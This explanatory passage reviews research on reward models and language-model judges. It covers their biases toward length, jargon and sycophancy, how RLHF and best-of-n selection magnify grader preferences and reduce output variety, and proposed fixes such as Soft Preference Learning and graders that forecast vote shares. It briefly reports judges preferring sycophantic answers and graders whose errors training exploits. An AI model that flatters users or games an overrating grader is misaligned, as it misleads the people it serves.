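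The researchers made 100 pairs per habit and collected three human votes on each. Paid participants judged most of the pairs, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required technical knowledge. They then ran four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork data, and three language-model judges.

| Habit | Reward models preferred the exaggerated version | People preferred it |
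|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness were also far from people's.

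Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but contradicted the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Choosing at random would contradict it on 50% on average. The human majorities are noisy because each comes from only three votes.

The training data may explain some of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may therefore have amplified the raters' slight preference for jargon. Further training on pairs in which the worse answer had such a feature reduced the preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, with little loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark.

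This is indirect evidence about unusual answers. If graders give too much credit for common habits, a plain, specific answer without them will score too low. But length doesn't make a story predictable, and jargon may even make text less predictable. One of the paper's examples turns a simple sentence about blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis", which few people would write. A grader that prefers the second version isn't obviously favoring typical text.

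These tendencies also differ between older and newer graders. In their math experiment, Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers from about 171 words to 477. DeBERTa, an older reward model, then scored the correct answer above an incorrect one 83.7% of the time, up from 49.5%. The rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2% for AllenAI's newer model, and it also fell for the three Skywork models. These models' developers had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

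### Judges and predictable text

Language-model judges tend to favor their own writing (self-preference). They also find their own writing easy to predict, so they might simply prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. In the most relevant earlier study, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges give higher scores than people do to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The comparison with people makes this finding closer to the claim about unusual answers than a preference among raters would be. It still doesn't show that typicality is the cause, since predictable text may have other features that judges overvalue, such as length or polish.

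Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether judges acquire this preference during training. They followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each later stage of training. Models from every stage wrote short stories and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers calculated how much the difference in predictability between the two stories in a pair affected the judge's choice, after adjusting for length.

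Training made the models' stories more predictable. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7–9% less surprising per token than their own base model's, and stories from the trained Zephyr models were 24–25% less surprising, as measured by a base model from the other family.

Their choices as judges changed much less. On a pair with an average difference in predictability, the OLMo-2 base model favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points, and the fully trained model by about 2.8. Zephyr favored the less predictable story, by 0.8 points before training and 2.5 after. Only the 2.3-point figure was clearly different from zero. The researchers estimate that training could have added at most 2.7 points to either family's preference for predictable stories on an average pair, and about 5 on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

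This is decent evidence that training didn't give these two families a strong preference for predictable writing. It doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who asked whether judges favor predictable text more than people do and didn't ask whether training increases that preference. But the models have 7 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the judges most developers use, and the stories came from only ten prompts.

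The design also can't separate predictability from the stage of training. Each pair compared stories from two different training stages, and stories from later stages were more predictable. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for stage, some of the judges' apparent preferences changed direction. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether the judges prefer predictable stories, only about how far training could have changed that preference.

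Some judges made the opposite error. As a basic check, the researchers paired stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. When asked which text was better, every judge chose the intact story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, every trained model failed the check, and one version of Zephyr chose the shuffled text 87% of the time, apparently because it scored unusual text as creative. A developer who adds the word "creative" to a small judge's prompt to protect original writing could cause the judge to reward incoherent text.

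Judges can also reward difference in ordinary question answering. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions and measured how much of one answer's content was missing from the other. An increase of one standard deviation in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points with human researchers, and by considerably more with all four language-model judges. The analysis held length fixed, so the judges weren't just rewarding longer answers. However, content that one rival answer lacks may be common elsewhere, so an answer could do well on this measure by making a standard point that its rival omitted.

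### Scoring guides that list expected features

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of features a good answer should have. A rubric written by a person or a model can only include features its writer anticipated. For a story about grief, it might ask for sensory detail, a character who changes and a clear ending. A story in the form of a price list for a dead man's tools could be moving without a changing character or a clear ending. A judge that followed the rubric perfectly would still mark it down, so making the judge more accurate wouldn't fix the problem.

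The same thing can happen with factual questions. Hou and colleagues also used ResearchQA, a benchmark that takes its rubric items from published survey articles. If an answer drew on a good study that the survey left out, those items would give it no credit for using that study.

This argument is plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it separately. Researchers could have people rate the same answers twice, once overall and once with the rubric, and check whether the rubric lowers the scores of unusual answers more than those of typical ones. The result would probably depend on the rubric's wording, since the price list could more easily meet the criterion "makes the reader feel the loss" than "includes sensory detail."

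### Human stories and machine stories

Creative writing offers a more direct test, because human stories are often less predictable than those by language models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and a language-model judge rated human and AI stories on 11 dimensions of creativity, with authorship hidden from both. The judge's ratings favored the AI stories and differed significantly from the human ratings on all 11 dimensions. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite Tutone and colleagues (2026), who found that a judge preferred a typical AI style to the unpredictability of human stories.

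These results fit the claim that judges mark down unusual writing, but human and AI stories differ in many other ways. AI stories tend to have clean grammar and tidy endings, and they may be closer in style to the judge's own writing. A judge that overvalued any of these traits would favor AI stories even if it did not mark down unusual ideas.

Results from *Verbalized Sampling* suggest the opposite. The paper is named after a prompting method in which a user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. The prompt can also ask for answers that each have a probability below 10%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the method to get more varied poems, stories and jokes, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score their quality. The table shows results for the basic version of the method, averaged over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

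| Task | Variety, ordinary prompt | Variety, verbalized sampling | Quality, ordinary prompt | Quality, verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

Variety roughly doubled for poems and jokes, while the judge's scores fell by about a point. Scores fell more for stories, perhaps because models write slightly worse stories when they have to produce several in one response, rather than because the content was unusual. When the researchers asked for several stories at once without mentioning probabilities, the stories were less varied but scored almost as low, averaging 56.9.

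A judge that heavily penalized unusual writing would probably have taken off more points than this. But a varied set of stories need not include very unusual ones, since a model can switch between five familiar plots. The human raters in this study judged only how similar the outputs were, so there are no human quality scores to compare with Claude's. If people thought the varied stories were better, even a small drop in Claude's score would be a mistake.

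### Pairs that people like equally

A decisive test would use pairs of answers to the same prompt that people rate equally on average but that differ in how typical they are. The two answers should be similar in length and format, since these also affect graders' scores. Several language models unrelated to the grader would measure typicality. An unbiased grader should score the more typical answer higher in about half of the pairs. If a grader favored the more typical answer 55% of the time, the test would need roughly 780 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

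Matching typical and unusual answers by their average ratings is hard because the averages are noisy. Suppose typical answers have a true average of 3.4 and unusual ones 2.8, and researchers select a pair in which both averaged 3.1. The typical answer was probably rated a little too low and the unusual one a little too high. If the averages within each group have a reliability of 0.74, the best estimates of the true values are 3.18 and 3.02. With a reliability of 0.34, they are 3.30 and 2.90. A perfect grader would then prefer the typical answer in most of the pairs and look biased against unusual ones. To check for this, researchers could match the pairs using half of the raters and compare the answers again using the other half.

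Nobody appears to have run this test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested people rather than graders, and they matched answers on correctness, not overall rating. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) collected human choices for 900 pairs of images, but one image in each pair was meant to match the description better. Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat data would allow a rough version of the test, since 25 people rated each of 15 answers per prompt. However, language models wrote those answers, so few are likely to be really unusual.

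Nik Khah and Bahreini came closest. They wanted pairs of stories by one model, at one stage of training, that differed in predictability but not in quality. They tried three ways of making such pairs with the fully trained Zephyr model. Two worked, and they scored the stories in four pairs from each for coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which story was which.

| Method | Change in surprise per token | Coherence, less predictable stories | Coherence, partner stories |
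|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an improbable story | −0.03 | not scored | not scored |
| Raise the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | +0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Choose from ordinary stories | +0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

In one of the four pairs of stories written at different temperatures, the higher-temperature story, which scored 3, was the more predictable one.

The instruction had no clear effect, even though it resembled the one in *Verbalized Sampling*. Zephyr mostly responded with melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be what a base model would predict in a story. *Verbalized Sampling* found that more capable models benefited more from its method, so a more capable model than Zephyr might do better.

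Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose improbable words more often, made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that has supposedly not existed for centuries, but a paragraph later somebody must have erased it. The third method used ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones also had serious breaks in logic. The researchers had decided beforehand that every less predictable story must score at least 3, so they stopped without showing the pairs to any judge.

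### When a lower score is correct

An answer can be unusual because it is flawed. Of the eight less predictable stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini read, three scored 2 or lower for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs and found it more creative in six. A judge that made the same choices would have agreed with these two human readers.

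These are very small numbers from one weak model, and the researchers were the only readers. They had also picked four of the pairs because the stories in them differed most in predictability. But the general pattern is plausible. The researchers cite earlier work in which raising the temperature increased incoherence more than novelty, and other work which found that the quality of generated text falls when it is either very improbable or very probable. Jiang and colleagues found that perplexity tracked people's average ratings better than most reward models did, so predictability seems to carry some information about quality.

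A grader that can't tell whether a story makes sense might therefore do fairly well by favoring predictable ones. Based on the counts above, if we drew one story at random from each group and exactly one was incoherent, it would be the less predictable story 81% of the time. But favoring predictability would fail on good unusual stories. One of the less predictable stories scored 4.5 for coherence, and both readers agreed that it was better and more creative than its partner. A grader favoring predictability would have chosen the partner, which scored 2.

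To criticize a grader fairly, researchers therefore have to start from unusual answers that people have independently judged to be good. Human writing is a more promising source of these than a language model at a high temperature, because people can write surprising sentences that still make sense. Researchers could take published stories that many readers have rated, find model-written stories with the same average rating, and compare the grader's scores for the two groups. They would still need to match the stories for length and polish, or use only human stories and compare the predictable ones with the surprising ones. Using only human stories would also keep any preference for a particular model's style from affecting the comparison.

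## What happens when the grader steers training

When developers train a language model against a grader, small differences in score can become large differences in how often the model gives each answer. Developers rarely want the highest possible reward at any cost, because a model that pursues reward alone may learn odd outputs that the grader overrates. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write it as

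average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages this over the answers the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets how much each unit of change costs. The model that does best on this objective follows a simple formula:

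new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / β)

Here *r* is the answer's reward, and ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1.

Suppose a model writes answers A and B 50% of the time each before training, and A's reward is 0.37 higher, which is the gap a reward model learns when 59% of people vote for A. If β is 1, the trained model will write A 59% of the time, the same as A's share of the vote. If β is 0.1, it will write A about 97.5% of the time.

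The table shows why the second model goes so far. It compares four possible shares for A when β is 0.1.

| Share of outputs that are A | Gain in average reward | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 59% | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 97.5% | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.116 |
| 100% | 0.183 | 0.069 | 0.114 |

Because the penalty is so small, the model scores best by writing A almost every time. If β were 1, the penalties would be ten times larger, and a 97.5% share for A would raise the reward by 0.17 but incur a penalty of 0.58.

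In practice β is usually small, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They show that when two answers start out equally likely, the trained model's odds of giving the more popular one equal the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. For typical values of β, that is between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, however, so dividing every reward by ten changes the solution in the same way as multiplying β by ten.

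The formula also magnifies a grader's mistakes. If a reward model scores the river metaphor 2.0 and the weaver metaphor −1.0 even though people like them equally, a model trained with β = 1 will choose the river 95% of the time. With β = 0.1, it will practically never choose the weaver.

All of this describes where perfect training would end, and developers often stop before then. But some drop the penalty altogether. Xiao and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained model without the penalty always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

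### Keeping the best of several answers

Developers can get a similar effect without training by generating *n* answers to a request and keeping the one with the highest score. If A and B are equally likely and A scores higher, B is kept only when all *n* answers are B, so the probability of keeping A is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. This is 75% with two answers, 97% with five and 99.998% with sixteen.

The size of the reward gap makes no difference here. A would win just as often if its reward were only 0.001 higher, whereas training with β = 0.1 would barely move its share from 50%. So even if a grader correctly gave two contested answers nearly equal scores, one of them would still win almost every time.

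Best-of-*n* can also favor an uncommon answer. Suppose a model writes the weaver 10% of the time and the grader scores it above everything else. With 16 attempts, the weaver will win 81% of the time, because it only has to appear once. If the grader scores it below everything else, it will win only if all 16 attempts produce it. Best-of-*n* would therefore make unusual answers rarer if the grader marks them down, and more common if it overrates them.

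*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes best-of-*n* using an answer's rank, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If the reward is the logarithm of this rank, the standard objective with β = 1/(*n* − 1) produces the same mix of outputs as best-of-*n*, assuming there are many possible answers, all with different scores. Keeping the best of 16 is therefore equivalent to a β of about 0.07, well within the usual range for training.

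They also propose training on ranks, which they transform to suit the selection that will follow. On datasets of helpful answers, harmless answers and Reddit summaries, this improved win rates after selection by up to 3–8% over other methods. They call the conversion to ranks "calibration", but it doesn't involve the share of people who prefer an answer. It could even make matters worse for contested answers, because if a grader gives twenty metaphors almost the same score, their ranks will still run from bottom to top, as they would if some were excellent and others terrible.

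### Preference collapse and the matching correction

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. Slocum and colleagues blame small values of β, but Xiao and colleagues focus on the starting model, which can distort the result even when β is 1.

Suppose 59% of people prefer the weaver, but the starting model writes the river more often. The table gives the weaver's share after training.

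| Weaver's share before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 14% | 81% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 28% |

Only the first row's β = 1 result matches the vote. A large β leaves the starting model's behavior mostly unchanged, and a small β exaggerates the grader's preferences. There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel.

Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven starting models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and calculating how likely the model was to write one rather than the other. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1.

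That explanation also weakens the result, because the odds between two exact texts don't show how often a model expresses each idea, which is what matters for minority opinions. A model can express "time is a weaver" in thousands of ways, each of them very improbable. Similarly, a particular 200-word answer is far less probable than a particular 20-word one, but a model may still write long answers most of the time because there are so many of them.

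Their correction replaces the penalty with a reward for spreading probability across answers. The new objective is the average of *r* − log(new probability), and its solution is

new probability ∝ exp(*r*)

The formula no longer includes the starting model or β. In the example with A and B, the trained model would write A 59% of the time, whatever their starting shares were.

With real text, this version can produce gibberish. For OPT-1.3B, a small model, the perplexity of the output was more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. This can happen when bad answers far outnumber good ones. If there were one good answer and a thousand bad ones, and each bad answer would get 5% of the vote against the good one, the model would give each bad answer a nineteenth of the good answer's probability. Together, the bad answers would be more than 50 times as likely as the good one,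 so the model would write the good answer less than 2% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the correction only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep a penalty for everything else. They tested this on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. These are the Llama results with β = 1 and one of their better settings.

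| Measure | Standard penalty | Matching correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average response length | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy of outputs | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The corrected model's preferences were closer to the reward model's, but its entropy fell, which suggests less varied output. The researchers think the method may have made already likely answers even more likely. This is disappointing for a method meant to protect minority preferences, although the change in length makes the comparison harder to interpret.

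The correction is also meant to match the reward model's preferences, not people's, so a model that perfectly matched a poorly calibrated reward model would reproduce its errors.

Matching the split among raters isn't always desirable. If 80% of raters choose a correct answer and 20% choose a wrong one by mistake, a model that matches them will be wrong 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that exaggerating the majority preference somewhat can help in such cases.

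### How similar models' answers are

If training exaggerates majority preferences, trained models should repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues looked for repetition by calculating the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

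Researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

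Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities are less impressive than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by having a language model label them and by clustering the embeddings.

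| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labeled by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs from Jiang and colleagues | not reported | 61% |

The last figure comes from a test with min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is supposed to increase variety. The figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so some repetition remains after the stricter comparison.

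The stricter comparison may be slightly too strict. Language models wrote all the answers, so if they share a writing style, that style could raise the similarity of answers with different ideas. We would need answers written by people to know how much repetition is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

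Schaeffer and colleagues also challenge the claim that metaphors for time fall into two clusters, the river and the weaver. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used the river, 4.5% used a thief and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers were even more concentrated on one metaphor than that claim suggests, with a long list of rare alternatives. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the least variety within each model.

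The river's dominance could still fairly reflect human writing, since people have compared time to a river at least since Heraclitus. If 90% of people would write the same thing, a model that does so 90% of the time has not lost anything.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also address variety during training, partly because min-p sampling left so much repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is poor evidence against all changes made after training, particularly since human evaluations by min-p's own developers show no clear gain in variety. They tested five rewordings of the request on 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery increased the spread of the embeddings most.

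The evidence that rewording produces new ideas is weaker. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of all answers that it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the change was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

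With the original wording, these newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 within a model. The topics and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results show no sign that developers have fixed the problem.

### When models lose their variety

Repetition doesn't show that graders are responsible, because models also learn from similar web pages and from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. Comparing one model before and after each stage of training is more informative.

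*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did this with Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released the intermediate versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as the standard objective. The last stage was reinforcement learning. Another version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages.

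The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how different the answers' embeddings were. The table shows how much each stage changed this variety, in percentage points, with the base model's level set at 100%.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
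| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples, when no grader was scoring the model's answers. Which examples the model imitated also mattered. Think learned from the output of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think and regained some of the variety Think had lost.

DPO removed about 37% of the variety that Instruct still had, compared with about 11% for Think. Instruct's preference data included comparisons judged by a GPT model, so a grader's preferences may have contributed to the larger loss. But the two models' data also differed in other ways, and Karouzos and colleagues believe DPO removed less from Think because Think had little variety left.

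The rewards in the reinforcement learning stage came from checks that a program can make, such as whether an answer is correct, so this stage doesn't test reward models. It still shows that a reliable grader can reduce variety. On grade-school math, Instruct lost variety equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, as it settled on one way of solving the problems. But on average the stage slightly increased Think's variety, even though the developers used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The formula predicts that training moves toward a single answer, but real training evidently doesn't always do so.

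Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on an instruction-following test. Most of the loss on the instruction-following test was therefore a narrowing of good answers.

For short stories, Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's variety, while a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would see a large improvement but not the loss of variety. The stories may well be much better, since base models often write poorly, but a judge that reads one story at a time can't penalize a model for repeating itself.

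In other experiments, preference training accounted for more of the lost variety. Kirk and colleagues (2024), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that variety in model-written stories dropped most at the DPO stage. The order of the training stages and the choice of examples probably explain much of the disagreement, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left.

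Even a slight preference for familiar text among raters could have a large effect after training. If raters favor such text as much as *Verbalized Sampling* estimated, the more familiar of two short stories would typically win about 56% of the vote. If a reward model learned that preference exactly, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the more familiar story's odds by about ten, on top of any advantage it had before training.

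None of these experiments changes only the grader. Researchers could isolate the grader's effect by training copies of one model with the same prompts, algorithm and β, but different reward models. One reward model might learn from majority labels and another from every individual vote. If the copy trained with the majority-label reward model repeated itself more, the difference would come from the grader. People would also have to rate the outputs, since a poor grader could increase variety by rewarding nonsense.

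### Training that preserves variety

Slocum and colleagues changed the penalty and kept the preference data the same. The KL penalty does two jobs, they point out, because it keeps the model close to its starting point and also discourages it from concentrating on a few answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own setting. β controls the pull toward the starting model, α controls the reward for variety, and the solution becomes

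new probability ∝ (old probability)^(β/α) × exp(*r* / α)

If α equals β, this is the standard formula. When β is 0.1 and A and B start out equally likely, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers A's share from 97.5% to 86%. Raising α to 1 lowers it to 59%, the same as A's share of the vote.

Raising α all the way to 1 also shrinks the differences between the starting model's probabilities. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that was a million times less likely than another under the starting model becomes only four times less likely, unless the grader scores them differently. The trained model would lose much of the starting model's ability to write sensible text. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate settings worked best.

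Researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, once with DPO and once with a version of their own method that also needs no separate reward model. In one example, they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model trained with DPO repeatedly named the doctor Amelia and often gave her the same relationship to the patient. Raising the sampling temperature made its stories more varied, but some broke down into stray code and made-up words. The model trained with the new method gave more varied names and families, with fewer of these failures.

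In a broader test, they generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared three measures of variety with three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine pairs of measures, and beat every sampling method they tried on six of them. Quality still fell as they increased variety, though the answers never became mostly nonsense.

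On math problems, the new method's benefit depended on difficulty. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where trying an unusual approach mostly wastes an attempt. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match ordinary DPO's result with 128.

The experiment is good evidence that the training objective affects variety, since the preference data stayed the same while the penalty changed. It is weaker evidence about quality. The first quality measure was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the same dataset used for training. The second was Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o mini judged answers mostly about programming, business and software. The third was how probable the answers were under the starting model, which favors familiar text by design. No people rated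 the more varied answers, so readers might like them more or less than these scores suggest.

Other researchers have built variety into preference training more directly, and Karouzos and colleagues list several such methods from 2025. Rewarding variety alone would encourage gibberish, so these methods also need a measure of quality. For open-ended writing, that measure is usually a grader or the preference data used to train one.

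This limits how much a reward for variety can help unusual answers that a grader scores badly. In the made-up example with five readers, the reward model scored the river 2.0 and the slow leak −2.0, although two of the five preferred the slow leak. If both metaphors start out equally likely, the trained model would choose the slow leak less than 2% of the time, even with α = 1. Raising α to about 10 would bring that close to 40%, but it would also shrink every other difference in reward by the same factor, including the differences between good metaphors and bad ones.

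## Graders that predict the spread of opinion

A grader could predict the share of people who prefer one answer to another, such as 60% for the river over the weaver, instead of giving each answer a single reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a partial version of this, with models that predict a range of scores for each answer, but researchers can check a share directly against votes.

### Scoring a forecast of 60%

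One vote can't show whether a forecast of 60% was right, so researchers need a score that favors accurate forecasts over many votes. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability that a rater picks the river, and *y* is 1 if the rater does and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If 60% of people prefer the river, the average score is

0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*² = (*p* − 0.6)² + 0.24

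The table compares this with the average absolute error, which leaves out the squaring.

| Forecast for the river | Average Brier score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Brier score is lowest when the forecast equals the true share, which makes it a *proper scoring rule*. Absolute error is not proper, because a grader would minimize it by predicting that everyone prefers the river. The logarithmic loss used to train conventional reward models is also proper, but it can't teach a model how opinion was split if developers replace the votes with majority labels, because the "true share" in the data is then 100%.

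The Brier score also penalizes forecasts that are right only on average. Suppose the first answer gets 90% of the votes in half the pairs and 50% in the rest. A grader that always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it never identifies a contested pair. Its average Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a grader that predicts each pair's true share.

### An early attempt with simulated votes

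In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) kept the ordinary reward model but adjusted its training according to how contested each pair of answers seemed. They first tested how well an existing reward model, built on DeBERTa-V3, predicted splits of opinion. They took 25 pairs from each of six datasets and asked three annotators to guess how many of ten people would prefer each answer. They treated the average of the three guesses as the true split.

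The annotators also sorted the pairs by whether the prompt allowed several correct answers. The reward model's predictions correlated at 0.57 with the guessed splits on prompts that did, and at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. Range restriction may explain some of that difference, because guesses about open-ended prompts probably stay closer to five against five. But the model's average error, which doesn't depend on correlation, was also larger on open-ended prompts, at 26 percentage points compared with 16. On pairs in which one answer paraphrased the other, the correlation was 0.63, almost the same as for other pairs, although the researchers had expected the model to do worse on them.

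To estimate disagreement in the training data, Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama-3-70B judge every pair ten times, with some randomness. They turned the votes into a margin:

*m* = |votes for A − 5| / 5

The margin *m* is 1 if all ten votes agree, 0.2 if they split 6–4, and 0 if they split 5–5. The new training loss subtracts *m* from the gap between the chosen answer's reward and the other answer's. A unanimous pair therefore needs a gap one point larger than an evenly split pair does to reach the same loss.

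| Prompts | Pairs | Correlation, ordinary loss | Correlation, with margin | Average error, ordinary loss | Average error, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 26 points | 23 points |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 16 points | 16 points |

On open-ended prompts from the two datasets the reward model had not trained on, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but there were only 34 such pairs. The target is also only three people's guesses about what ten others would say.

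The margin loss isn't a proper scoring rule either. If a dataset contained every vote and the simulated votes matched them, the grader would forecast about 61% for a pair that split 60:40 and about 95% for a pair that split 90:10. The method therefore separates contested pairs from clear ones partly by overstating agreement on the clear ones.

### Training a judge to state a percentage

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state directly what share of people would prefer an answer. Given a prompt and two answers, A and B, the judge outputs the probability that B is better, usually after some written reasoning.

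This requires many votes, which the researchers got from Gemini-2.5-Flash. For each vote, Gemini played one of seven characters, including a safety advocate, a champion of concision, a creative critic and an "everyday user". The everyday user had four times the weight of any other character. If seven of ten votes favored B, the target was 70%. The answers came from 11 open models of the Alpaca and Vicuna generation.

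With a budget of 50,000 votes, the researchers could collect ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs or one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. They used a different training method for each option.

When each pair had ten votes, the judge learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) from examples that contained the observed share of votes, such as 0.7. In one version, the examples also included reasoning that Gemini had written to fit that share.

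With one vote per pair, there is no share to imitate, so they used reinforcement learning. The judge wrote a probability *p* and received a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², or zero if its output contained no readable number. If the true share is *p*\*, the average reward for a readable answer is

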